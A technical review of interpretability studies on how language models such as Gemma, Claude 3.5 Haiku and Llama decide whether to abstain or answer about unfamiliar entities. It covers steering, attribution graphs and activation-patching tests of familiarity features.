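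The more important limit is that Brzezinka edited every position, which changed the activations at the name, at the final prompt token and at each word of the answer. The experiment can't show which of these changes matters. The model may use a familiarity signal at the name to determine whether to abstain, or the direction may act directly on the words the model is about to write.

Comparisons without steering give some reason to doubt that familiarity alone normally determines whether the model abstains. A familiarity measure based on the concentration of MLP activations predicted which questions about famous athletes the model would decline, with an AUROC of 0.955. For unfamiliar athletes, the AUROC was only about 0.6, with intervals that included chance, yet steering could still raise or eliminate abstention in those groups.

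Brzezinka points out that a direction can have a causal effect even where its natural variation predicts little. Still, differences in this measure of familiarity explained little of why Gemma-4-12B declined to answer about some unfamiliar athletes and not others. All the unfamiliar athletes may fall below whatever level of familiarity the model needs, and some other factor may determine which ones it declines to answer about.

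Abstention was much easier to predict from later layers, where probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 among the unfamiliar athletes. Brzezinka therefore built a second direction at layer 44 from the difference between questions the model declined and questions it answered. Using it to steer away from refusal cut the abstention rate for unfamiliar athletes from 73 to 36 percent. Steering toward refusal raised that rate by only 5 to 7 percentage points and had no effect on famous athletes.

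So the direction that best reflects the model's decision was less effective at changing it than the familiarity direction 14 layers earlier. This may be because an earlier edit can affect more of the model's layers. An edit at layer 44 may leave the facts about a famous athlete intact, and those facts could be enough for the model to answer.

### Steering in other languages

The Gemma-4 results also show that this kind of steering works in Polish. The evidence from Arabic is much weaker and comes from a forum post about an experiment on the base version of Gemma 2 2B. The experiment took transcoder features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for the fabricated Michael Batkin and turned them on for Batkin.

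In English, the model's probability that Batkin plays basketball rose from 3.4 to 12.5 percent when the features were set to twice their values for Jordan. At five times Jordan's values, it fell to 1.6 percent. In Arabic, the expected word for "ball" became more likely at Jordan's values but much less likely at double strength. A similar edit based on the Eiffel Tower still worked at double strength in Arabic, although it made the model more likely to place an invented tower in Dubai.

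The author suggests that steering has a narrower safe range in Arabic and that the range depends on the entity. This may be right, but the evidence is only a handful of prompts. The edit also involved 4,697 features, many of which presumably represent basketball or other facts about Jordan. Copying them gives Batkin some of Jordan's attributes, so a rise in "basketball" isn't evidence that a general familiarity signal caused the model to invent an answer.

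### More abstention or better abstention

A model that declines every question never confabulates, but it isn't useful. Steering would be more valuable if it improved calibration, so that the model abstained on unknown entities but still answered questions about known ones. Adding the same vector to every name may not do this.

Suppose each name has an unfamiliarity score u, and the model abstains when u is above a threshold t. If steering adds a constant c to every score, the model abstains when

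u + c > t, which is the same as u > t − c

Steering then works like lowering the threshold. Suppose two known names have scores of 1 and 3, two unknown names have scores of 2 and 5, and the model abstains when a score is above 4. It abstains only on the unknown name with a score of 5. Adding 2.5 to every score makes it abstain on both unknown names, but also on the known name that started at 3. No constant added to every score can separate the two groups, because one known name scores higher than one unknown name. Real models are not this simple, but Gemma-4 shows the same trade-off. One setting made it decline everything about famous athletes, and another made it answer everything about fabricated ones.

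Vicentino tested calibration directly in Qwen3.6-27B and found that steering with a single familiarity latent did not change it. Galeone and colleagues found that the direction that detects fabricated entities in Gemma 2 2B-IT has little effect on the model's behavior and is nearly unrelated to the direction that produces refusals.

Vicentino then switched off 200 latents at once, 0.3 percent of the autoencoder's dictionary. The effect differed by 4 to 8 standard deviations from that of switching off random sets of the same size. Vicentino used Claude to check the answers and found that the edit had made them worse, although an effect that large could easily be mistaken for a discovery about calibration. On questions about known entities, wrong answers rose from 62 to 77 percent and correct answers fell from 8 percent to zero. The remaining responses, which presumably include abstentions,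 fell from 30 to 23 percent.

Vicentino concludes that the edit induces confabulation and doesn't improve calibration. The result deserves some caution, because the model answers only 8 percent of questions correctly, so its knowledge of these "known" entities seems limited. Still, it shows why researchers need to check the answers to tell whether an effect is desirable, since random controls can show only that the effect is specific to certain latents.

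To improve calibration, an edit has to push known and unknown names in opposite directions. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, trained a model to do this for itself. They first asked the model each question 10 times. They labeled the question known if at least 7 answers were correct and unknown if at least 7 were wrong, and left out the rest. They then computed the known-unknown direction d from activations at the last token of the question and set a target for each activation x:

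target = x + αd for unknown questions

target = x − αd for known questions

Finally, they trained part of a single layer to produce these targets. The new weights push the activation one way or the other depending on the question, so after training nobody has to label questions or steer the model.

This reduced the rate at which the model attempted unknown questions by about 30 to 40 percent across three sets of short factual questions. On the set that used the entities Ferrando and colleagues collected, abstention on known questions fell from 8.9 percent before training to 6.8 percent after, so the model did not abstain more in general. On PopQA, however, accuracy on known questions fell from 91 to 85 percent.

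The improvement suggests that the activations already contained enough information to tell many known questions from unknown ones, and that the original model used it poorly. The improvement doesn't show that this information came from familiarity at the name. Yang and colleagues measured activations after the whole question, when the activations could also have encoded that the person was familiar but the fact was not.

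## The default abstention circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Steering a model into abstaining doesn't show how it abstains on its own. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced part of this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They argue that Haiku abstains by default when it acts as an assistant, and that familiarity with a name switches the default off.

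The main example is Michael Batkin, a made-up person. When Haiku was given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, it continued with pickleball. When asked in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, it apologized and said that it could find no definitive record of him.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A neuron in an MLP usually responds to many unrelated things, so a diagram of Haiku's neurons would be very hard to read. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that approximates the outputs of all of Haiku's MLPs using 30 million features. As with the latents of a sparse autoencoder, most of these features are zero on any given token.

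Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method in detail. At layer l, the transcoder reads the residual stream x(l) and computes its features:

a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l))

It then estimates the output of that layer's MLP from the features of this layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) a(1) + D(2→l) a(2) + … + D(l→l) a(l)

Swapping the MLPs for these estimates produces a replacement model, which only approximates the original. In a smaller 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in about half of their test cases, which excluded easy tokens. To study one prompt, they add back everything the features missed as error terms and fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. This local replacement model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but it may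 compute it differently.

An attribution graph is a diagram of that computation for one output token. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the candidate outputs. An arrow from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The arrows into t add up to its input before the JumpReLU threshold, and a negative arrow means that s inhibits t.

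A full graph can have millions of arrows, so an algorithm removes the nodes that matter least. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20 percent of the explained behavior. Researchers then label the remaining features, mostly by reading texts on which they are active, and group features with similar roles by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but none of the methods produced all the groupings they needed.

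These judgments affect the account of abstention. Lindsey and colleagues labeled their "unknown name" features based on their role in the circuit, and these features are consistently active on last names. Ferrando and colleagues instead chose their unknown-entity latent in Gemma by testing it on thousands of known and unknown names.

### The circuit for an unknown and a known name

The graph for Batkin explains the first token of Haiku's apology, which the model predicts at the final prompt token. Sports-related features promote the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features has a stronger effect and promotes the apology. In other texts, the "can't answer" features are active when an assistant questions a premise or says that it lacks information.

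The "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a human and an assistant. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names activate the unknown-name features, which also feed into the "can't answer" features. None of this input requires evidence that Batkin is obscure. Lindsey and colleagues infer that Haiku treats a question as unanswerable and a name as unfamiliar until something suppresses these features.

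Features specific to Michael Jordan activate a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features. Both the Jordan features and this group inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the group can also inhibit the unknown-name features. Separately, the Jordan features promote the answer "Basketball".

To illustrate this kind of default with made-up numbers, suppose a "can't answer" feature becomes active when its total input is above 1.

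| Name | Input from assistant features | Input from unknown-name features | Input from known-answer features | Total | "Can't answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | +6 | +3 | 0 | 9 | active |
| Jordan | +6 | 0 | −8 | −2 | inactive |

The real groups don't switch fully on and off. On the Jordan prompt, the "can't answer" and unknown-name groups were at 10 percent or less of their Batkin levels. But on the Batkin prompt, the known-answer group was at 28 percent of its Jordan level, even though Batkin doesn't exist.

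Lindsey and colleagues needed both prompts to find the inhibition because an attribution graph normally contains only active features. A graph for Jordan alone would leave out most of the "can't answer" features that his name suppresses.

### Turning the features up and down

A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions by changing features in Haiku itself. The table gives the results that *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports for one question about each name. A factor of −10 means the researchers set the features to ten times their original values with the sign reversed. If a feature was initially inactive, a positive factor is presumably relative to its value on another prompt.

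| Name in the question | Edit | Most likely start of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | none | apology 99.7% |
| Batkin | "can't answer" × −10 | chess 39%, tennis 11.5% |
| Batkin | known answer × 5 | chess 51%, tennis 14%, apology 9% |
| Batkin | unknown name × −20 | chess 88%, apology 1% |
| Jordan | none | basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | "can't answer" × 20 | apology 54%, basketball 34% |
| Jordan | known answer × −20 | opening bracket 91%, leading to words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
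| Jordan | unknown name × 20 | basketball 99% |

The results for Batkin fit the proposed circuit well. All three edits replaced the apology with an invented sport, usually chess.

The results for Jordan fit less well. If known-answer features suppress a default apology, reversing them should restore the apology, but Haiku gave odd answers that mostly suggested uncertainty. Turning up the unknown-name features had almost no effect, and stronger edits broke the model before it abstained. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicts the graph.

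All of these edits are also very large. The negative factors put the features into states that no real prompt could produce, because JumpReLU never outputs a negative value. Ameisen and colleagues explain that setting features to zero is often not enough to change the output, probably because the edits capture only part of the mechanism. They also typically try an edit at several layers and use the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues similarly conclude that the features they found in Haiku are only part of the explanation.

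When researchers hold attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another follows from the same weights that they used to draw the arrow between them. A fall in the "can't answer" features after an increase in the known-answer features is therefore almost automatic, which makes it weak evidence. The change from an apology to "Chess" is much better evidence, because the method doesn't guarantee it. But Lindsey and colleagues did not compare these edits with equally strong edits to random features. Ferrando and colleagues did make that comparison in Gemma.

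### A familiar researcher and the wrong paper

The circuit might explain some hallucinations. If a model recognizes a name but can't recall the requested fact, the name might still activate the known-answer features. These would suppress abstention, and the model would guess.

Lindsey and colleagues looked for this misfire by asking Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same question about the less famous Josh Batson, who co-wrote their study, Haiku said it couldn't confidently name a paper.

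For Batson, the "can't answer" features and two features for unknown names were active, and the known-answer features were inactive. Setting the known-answer features to a factor of 5 made Haiku describe Batson as a researcher with several papers, but it still declined to name one. At a factor of 15, it invented a work on business ethics called "The Batson Principle".

The weaker edit reduced the unknown-name and "can't answer" groups to 10 percent or less. Haiku began to answer but abstained later in the same sentence. Suppressing these features at the start of a response evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will invent the requested fact.

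For Karpathy, several known-answer features were active, but more weakly than for the Jordan prompt. Lindsey and colleagues then reversed them. At a factor of −5, the unknown-name and "can't answer" groups rose to between 32 and 63 percent. At −10, they reached 57 to 80 percent, and Haiku apologized and asked for more context instead of naming a paper. In the same response, it still said that Karpathy had written numerous influential papers, so the edit had not made it treat him as unknown.

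This is some evidence that recognition can suppress abstention, but Karpathy is a poor example of a model lacking the requested fact. In a longer version of its original answer, Haiku corrects itself and names "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did write. Haiku could apparently recall a suitable paper, so it was reasonable to attempt an answer, and its mistake was choosing the wrong paper first. This looks more like the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues described, in which a model draws on a real association but still gives a wrong answer. However, Haiku may have been able to recall the right paper only after its earlier sentences supplied more context.

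Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, goes further than the experiment when it says the study shows that misfires can occur when Claude recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. But Haiku had learned that Karpathy works on deep learning, which is why its wrong answer was plausible.

The known-answer group was at 28 percent for Batkin but at no more than 16 percent for Karpathy. If the two figures use the same scale, the group was more active when Haiku abstained than when it answered, the opposite of the expected pattern. Features specific to Karpathy may have supplied the missing inhibition, as the Jordan features do for Jordan. The unknown-name group differed in the expected direction and by much more, from 100 percent for Batkin to at most 16 percent for Karpathy.

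Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the known-answer features reflect a deeper awareness of what the model knows or a plausible guess based on the entity in the question. Such a guess would often be right about famous people but fail on obscure facts about them. To find out how often misfires cause hallucinations, researchers would need to compare these features across many wrong answers, correct answers and abstentions about familiar people.

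### Abstention by default or by detection

The Gemma latents suggest a slightly different picture, in which a model detects an unfamiliar name and abstains in response. Both pictures fit into one simple rule. Suppose a model abstains when

c + u − k > t

where c is the input that every question in a conversation supplies, u is the unfamiliarity signal, k is the familiarity signal and t is a threshold. If c is below t, the model abstains only when u is large enough, so abstention depends on detecting unfamiliarity. If c is above t, the model abstains unless k is large enough to prevent it, so abstention is the default.

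Ordinary names can't easily distinguish the default version from the detection version. Batkin has high u and low k, and Jordan has low u and high k, so both versions predict that the model will abstain for Batkin and answer for Jordan. They disagree when u and k are both near zero, where the default version predicts abstention and the detection version predicts an answer.

None of the edits to Haiku created this situation. Setting the unknown-name features to −20 times their value makes u strongly negative, which could cancel even a large c. A better test would set these features to zero on the Batkin prompt and check whether Haiku still apologizes. Another useful test would turn off the assistant features, which supply c, but Lindsey and colleagues changed only the other three groups.

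The main evidence for a default is therefore the arrows from the assistant features to the "can't answer" features. The change from "pickleball" to an apology is also consistent with a default, but a detector of unknown names that affects only conversations would produce the same change. The unknown-name features also contribute in the graph, so Haiku may combine a default with detection.

In Gemma 2 2B-IT, steering with the unknown-entity latent strongly increased abstention, while steering with the known-entity latent reduced it only slightly. In Haiku, by contrast, steering with the known-answer features made the model invent an answer, but steering with the unknown-name features did not make it abstain. The models may really differ, but the edits were not equivalent. Ferrando and colleagues also steered at the tokens just before the answer, where their unknown-entity direction may have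 acted more like Haiku's "can't answer" features.

Gemma's behavior without steering is harder to reconcile with a strong default, because it abstained on only 33 percent of Che and Li's questions about unknown entities. If abstention is Gemma's default, something other than accurate recall often overrides it.

The latents found in Gemma don't rule out such a default, because their autoencoders were trained on a base model's activations on pretraining text. Lindsey and colleagues trained Haiku's transcoder on both pretraining and fine-tuning data. While studying harmful requests, they noticed that dictionaries trained only on pretraining data had very few refusal features. Gemma Scope could lack features for abstaining as an assistant for the same reason.

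### Limits of the graphs and later tools

The account of the circuit comes from four questions, and Lindsey and colleagues limit their claims to the examples they studied. They gained satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. Obscure entities are particularly difficult because the transcoder is less likely to have learned features for them. Error terms, which have no interpretation, can then dominate the graph.

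The method also treats the model's attention weights as given, so the graphs don't show how the model sets them and can't test the proposal that familiarity makes later heads attend more to a name. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to cover this step. It expresses the two vectors that determine a head's attention score as sums of features, which turns the score into a sum over pairs of features, one from each vector.

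Kamath and colleagues used this analysis to study how Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. Certain heads attended to the right option partly because of "correct answer" features there, and moving those features to another option could change Haiku's choice. The same analysis at "Jordan" and "Batkin" could show whether known-entity features increase attention to a name.

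Other groups have started to reproduce circuit tracing outside Haiku. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* applied it to a simpler behavior than abstention. Neuronpedia describes joint replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations, including Anthropic, EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. The open library *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, can build attribution graphs for models that have transcoders and set individual features to any value.

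With these tools, researchers could set the unknown-name and assistant features to zero separately, on hundreds of names instead of four. The model would need to abstain in conversation, and its transcoders would need to be trained on conversations too. Otherwise, the features that produce the default abstention might be missing from the graph.

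## Testing whether the model uses the signal at its normal strength

Ferrando et al. and Lindsey et al. made edits so large that they may have worked through pathways the models don't ordinarily use. In October 2026, Che and Li therefore tested the familiarity signal at strengths it reaches on real names. The unknown-entity latent had almost no effect within its normal range, though it had a large effect when they pushed it far beyond that range. Their results are the strongest challenge to the claim that the signal controls abstention.

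### Association, control, sufficiency and use

Che and Li separate four claims about a feature. Association means that the feature takes different values on known and unknown names. Control means that changing the feature's value changes how often the model abstains. Sufficiency means that setting the feature on a known name to its value on an unknown name is enough to make the model treat the known name like the unknown one. Use means that the model's ordinary abstentions depend on the feature.

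A feature can have association and control without the other two properties. Suppose that unfamiliar names raise two quantities, A and B, but only B normally affects abstention. A has association because it separates known names from unknown ones. If a very large value of A disrupts later layers enough to make the model abstain, A also has control. But swapping the ordinary values of A between LeBron James and an obscure player would not affect whether the model abstains. The published evidence for the latents mostly concerns association and control.

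### Installation, removal and rescue

To test whether a feature is sufficient and whether the model uses it, Che and Li set the feature only to values it takes on ordinary, unedited prompts. They paired each question about a known entity with a question of the same type about an unknown one, and swapped the feature's values between the two.

Let Y(k, z) be the share of known names on which the model abstains when the feature has the value z, and Y(u, z) the same share for unknown names. If z_k and z_u are the natural values for the two names in a pair, the natural contrast is

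C = Y(u, z_u) − Y(k, z_k)

Installation copies the unknown name's value into the prompt about the known name, and removal does the reverse:

installation = [Y(k, z_u) − Y(k, z_k)] / C

removal = [Y(u, z_u) − Y(u, z_k)] / C

If installation is 1, copying the value makes the model abstain on known names as often as on unknown ones. If removal is 1, the model no longer abstains more often on unknown names than on known ones.

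In a made-up example, the unknown-entity latent, L15/11898, scores 0.5 at "James" and 5.1 at the last token of an obscure player's name. Gemma answers the question about James and declines the one about the obscure player. Raising the latent's score by one takes about 3.5 units of its direction, so installation adds 4.6 × 3.5 ≈ 16 units at "James". The edit has transferred the whole contrast for this pair if Gemma now declines to answer about James, and none of it if Gemma still answers. Removal subtracts 16 units at the obscure name and succeeds if Gemma starts to answer.

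Each pair gives an all-or-nothing result, so the fractions come from counting many pairs. Che and Li used 148 pairs in Gemma 2 2B-IT. Without edits, the model abstained on 45 of the known names and 86 of the unknown ones, a difference of 41. They then swapped the values within each pair along a known-unknown direction. Installation raised abstentions on the known names from 45 to 56, which is 11/41 = 0.27 of the difference. Removal lowered abstentions on the unknown names from 86 to 61, or 25/41 = 0.61.

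Rescue starts with a different edit, at an earlier layer, that makes the model abstain less on unknown names. The experimenters keep this edit in place but restore the feature to its natural value at a later layer. If the earlier edit worked by changing the feature, abstention should return:

rescue = (abstention after restoring − abstention with the earlier edit) / (unedited abstention − abstention with the earlier edit)

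In Gemma, an edit at layer 8 cut the abstentions on unknown names from 86 to 64. Restoring the direction at layer 15 brought back 2 of the 22 lost abstentions, a rescue score of 0.09. Che and Li measure use by the larger of the removal and rescue scores, because either test can miss a feature that the model uses.

### Normal and extreme values of the unknown-entity latent

When Che and Li repeated the published steering, abstention rose from 33.0 to 79.0 percent, an increase of 46.0 points (95 percent interval 40.5 to 51.5). The increase ranged from 42 points for songs to 52 for movies.

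They then used 400 new questions and edited only the final entity token. They set the latent to a chosen score instead of adding a fixed vector.

| Score of the unknown-entity latent | Abstention | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.0% | |
| 15.5, near the top of its natural range | 38.5% | +1.5 (−1.2 to 4.2) |
| 117.8, as in the published steering | 49.0% | +12.0 |

The value 15.5 was the 95th percentile in a separate development set. The median unedited score was 4.8, so a typical name's score rose by almost 11, more than twice the average gap between known and unknown names. Even so, the interval makes an increase of more than about 4 points in the abstention rate unlikely. The extreme value, nearly four times the highest unedited score in the sample (31.7), clearly had an effect. It turned 60 answers into abstentions and 12 abstentions into answers, which implies an interval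 of roughly 8 to 16 points for the increase.

We can conclude less from the small effect because all 400 names were already unknown to the model. The latent might have its full effect at a modest level, in which case raising it further would do nothing. Abstention had plenty of room to rise, since the model still answered 63 percent of the questions, but swapping the latent's values between known and unknown names is a better test of this possibility.

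Moderate edits to some other latents also have weak effects. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) tested autoencoder features associated with errors on multiple-choice questions, raising each by one, two and four standard deviations. The effect grew steadily with the size of the increase in 51.8 percent of 8,256 cases, compared with 46.6 percent for random active features.

### How much of the steering effect comes from later tokens

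At the same extreme strength, steering raised abstention by 46 points when applied to every token from the name onward, but by only 12 points when applied to the final entity token. Most of the published effect therefore seems to come from the edits at later tokens.

The two figures come from different sets of questions, so the 34-point difference does not measure exactly what the later tokens contribute. But Che and Li drew both sets from the same pool, with equal numbers of players, movies, songs and cities, and used the same prompts and labels. The baselines differed by only 4 points, about what chance would produce, so the choice of questions probably explains little of the gap.

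Evidence from the end of the prompt supports this reading. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) edited Gemma 2 2B only at the final prompt token, using a direction that separates upcoming refusals from wrong answers. Adding a vector 31 percent as long as the model's own turned 30 percent of 30 wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3 to 7 percent for two random directions. This edit was far smaller than Che and Li's edit at the name but had a larger effect, though the questions and the direction were different.

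Editing activations at the final prompt token may mostly change how the answer begins. In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei's strongest edits nearly always made wrong answers open with words typical of a refusal, such as "As", but only about a third became full refusals. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without editing any activations, produced refusals about as often. Such edits can therefore make the model refuse more often without changing whether it treats a name as familiar.

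### Common and rare names for the same thing

Che and Li tested the known-entity latent, L13/7957, with pairs of names for the same entity, one common and one rare. For example, they asked for the genre of the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and of "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs, the common name raised both the latent's activation and the accuracy of Gemma's answers. They then copied activations from the common name's last token to the rare name's last token.

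| Comparison with the unedited rare name | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|
| Using the common name | +11.2 (7.6 to 14.8) |
| Copying the full activation | +10.6 (7.2 to 14.0) |
| Copying only the known-entity latent's value | −0.2 (−2.0 to 1.6) |

Copying the full activation shows how much an edit at this token and layer can achieve. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend it as the reference for judging any smaller part of an activation. They also point out that copying one position in one layer needn't reproduce the full effect of changing the input, because the model can still draw on other positions. Here, copying the full activation recovered almost the whole gain in accuracy, so the relevant information did pass through this token, but the latent's value accounted for none of the gain.

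A single familiarity score can't identify the game the way a full activation can. If "BFP4F" doesn't lead Gemma to the right game, making the name seem more familiar won't help it find the genre. The test therefore counts against a specific version of the causal claim, in which the facts are already available at the rare name and low familiarity stops later layers from using them. It does not test whether the latent affects abstention.

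### Swapping values between known and unknown names

The most direct tests of abstention use matched known and unknown names. Che and Li tested both published latents in Gemma 2 2B-IT. They also tested a known-unknown direction in Gemma and another in Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, each fitted at the final entity token in layer 15 on entities that were not in the test.

| Feature | Pairs | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
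|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma | 148 | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | not tested |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma | 148 | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | not tested |
| Known-unknown direction, Gemma | 148 | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| Known-unknown direction, Llama | 400 | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |

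None of the four intervals excludes zero, so neither latent has a clear effect in either direction. For example, installing the unknown-entity latent's value turned 13 answers into abstentions and 8 abstentions into answers. These opposite changes suggest that much of the effect is a general disturbance rather than a consistent push toward abstention.

With only 148 pairs, the intervals are wide, and the unknown-entity latent could account for anywhere from none to a third of the natural contrast. But the data make it unlikely that either latent alone accounts for most of the difference in abstention between known and unknown names.

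The pairs may also be unusual. Gemma abstained on 58 percent of their unknown names, compared with 33 and 37 percent of the unknown names in the two sets of 400 questions. It also abstained on 30 percent of the pairs' known names, nearly as often as on the unknown names in those sets. Something besides familiarity, perhaps the type of question, must strongly affect how often Gemma abstains.

Che and Li don't report copying the full activation for these pairs, so we don't know how much of the contrast any edit at Gemma's final entity token could transfer. If copying the full activation transferred only half of the contrast, the direction's installation score of 0.27 would be more than half of what is possible. This doesn't affect the conclusion about Llama, where the direction alone transferred 0.89 of the contrast.

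### Controls that produced large effects

Weak results would be uninformative if edits at natural values never had much effect. To check whether such edits can work, Che and Li built a direction in Gemma from pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they instruct the model to answer or refuse. Setting the value along this direction to its average on refusal prompts, at the final prompt token in layer 15, raised refusals by 29 points (18 to 39) on 100 prompts.

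The other control was a set of 147 autoencoder features in Pythia 70M, a very small model, that track whether a subject is singular or plural. The model needs this information to predict "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". On 232 pairs with new nouns, installation and removal were both about 0.95 and rescue was 0.88. The features are therefore nearly sufficient to produce this behavior, and the model depends on them.

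These controls are easier cases than the familiarity latents. In both, the edited token comes immediately before the word or response being measured, while the effect of editing a name must usually pass through several more tokens. The agreement test also changes many features at six places in the model instead of one latent at one place. Llama's known-unknown direction is a more relevant comparison, because a natural value of that direction at the final entity token can have a large effect on abstention.

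### Why Llama and Gemma show opposite patterns

In Llama, installing the direction's values raised abstentions on known names from 120 to 280 of 400, close to the 299 on unknown names. But removing those values from unknown names lowered abstentions only from 299 to 287. In Gemma, removal had a much larger effect than installation.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why installing a signal and removing it can give different results. If either of two signals is enough to cause abstention (an OR gate), installing one causes it, but removing one doesn't prevent it because the other remains. If abstention requires both signals (an AND gate), removing either one prevents it, but installing only one doesn't cause it.

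A rescue experiment can also distinguish the two gates. If an earlier edit switches off both signals, restoring one of them should bring back abstention under an OR gate but not under an AND gate.

| | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | high | low | high |
| Llama direction | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| AND gate | low | high | low |
| Gemma direction | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |

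Gemma fits the AND pattern on all three tests. The other requirement could be a lack of usable facts about the entity. After installation, the vector at "James" has an unfamiliar value along one direction, but it still contains LeBron James's team and sport, which might be enough for Gemma to answer. An obscure player's vector has few such facts, so abstention may depend more on the unfamiliarity signal. Removing that signal would then lead Gemma to answer without the relevant facts. Che and Li did not test this explanation.

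Llama fits the OR pattern on installation and removal but not on rescue. An edit at layer 12 cut its abstentions on unknown names from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction at layer 15 recovered only 13 of the 50 lost abstentions. If the direction were one of two interchangeable signals, restoring it should have recovered most of them. The earlier edit may have acted mainly through something other than this direction. The 50 questions could also be atypical, because Llama still abstained on the other 249 after the edit.

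The gates are simplifications, since real signals vary in strength and their effects can add up. The comparison between models is also imperfect, because layer 15 is a little over halfway through Gemma's 26 layers but slightly before the middle of Llama's 32. Part of the difference could therefore come from editing the two models at different stages of recall. The results do show that a high score on one test doesn't guarantee a high score on another, even for the same direction.

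### Replies open to defenders of the latents

Ferrando and colleagues don't appear to have published a response to the audit. Defenders of the causal claim could still argue that the audit's tests miss real effects.

When experimenters disable one part of a model, other parts sometimes compensate, which is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) reports this for attention layers during factual recall. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports it for individual attention heads across model sizes and families, though the repair was imperfect. Removing a feature could therefore make it look less important than it is.

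Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components replaced about 70 percent of a lost effect. If the same happened here, the true effects would be the measured ones divided by 0.3, so Llama's removal score of 0.07 would become about 0.2 and the known-entity latent's 0.20 would become 0.65. These figures are rough because the 70 percent refers to attention layers and logits, not to familiarity features and abstention, but they show that the weak removal results are poor evidence that the model doesn't use a feature. Backup components are a less natural explanation for the weak installation results, because installation adds a signal instead of removing one.

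A related process could weaken installation. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found evidence in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that later layers pull disturbed activations back toward regions typical of natural text (*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*). They propose that steering works when it moves an activation from one such region to another. In Gemma, the activation for a familiar name might return to the "familiar" region after one value is changed to an unfamiliar one, while an extreme edit might push it out. This would explain why 15.5 did almost nothing and 117.8 had an effect. It would also mean that the latent's normal variation is not enough by itself to change the model's behavior, as Che and Li concluded.

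Familiarity may be spread over several latents, so swapping one leaves the rest unchanged. The Gemma results partly support this. On the same 148 pairs, removing the known-unknown direction eliminated 0.61 of the contrast, compared with 0.07 and 0.20 for the latents. For installation, the direction's interval overlaps those of the latents, so its advantage is less certain.

Vicentino also found that steering one familiarity latent in Qwen3.6-27B did not change calibration, while switching off 200 had a large but harmful effect. A set of latents might therefore pass tests that each of them fails alone. Even so, L15/11898 and L13/7957 would not be the mechanism by themselves. The direction may also contain more than familiarity.

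The model might store the same information at several tokens and layers, so an edit at one token may remove only part of it. In the refusal control, removing the direction at one token and layer lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it at every token and layer lowered them by 45. If familiarity behaves similarly, small effects from removing it at the final entity token would be expected.

Research on abstention supports the same conclusion. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and found that the balance between answering and abstaining depends on a median of 5.2 percent of their attention heads and MLPs. These components are spread over many layers, so a single edit is unlikely to capture all of them. However, the study covered missing context and questions with no definite answer as well as unfamiliar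 names.

This argument defends the broad claim that the model uses familiarity somewhere. It is a weaker defense of the claim that the signal at the final entity token controls abstention, since Ferrando and colleagues found the latents at that token.

An autoencoder latent has one direction for reading its value and another for writing it, so different edits can produce the same score. Che and Li compared two ways of editing the agreement features. One added the features' decoder directions, and the other searched for a change that made the encoder return almost exactly the requested values. The second method came much closer to those values, but installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. Later layers respond to the whole residual stream, so an edit can match a feature's score without producing a natural activation.

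Natural values can also produce misleading successes. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) showed that copying a value along one direction can activate a normally dormant pathway. This can happen if the direction has one component that varies between prompts but doesn't affect the output, and another that affects the output but normally hardly varies. Che and Li note that the original argument concerns activations inside MLPs and that the residual stream, where they made their edits, should be less prone to the problem.

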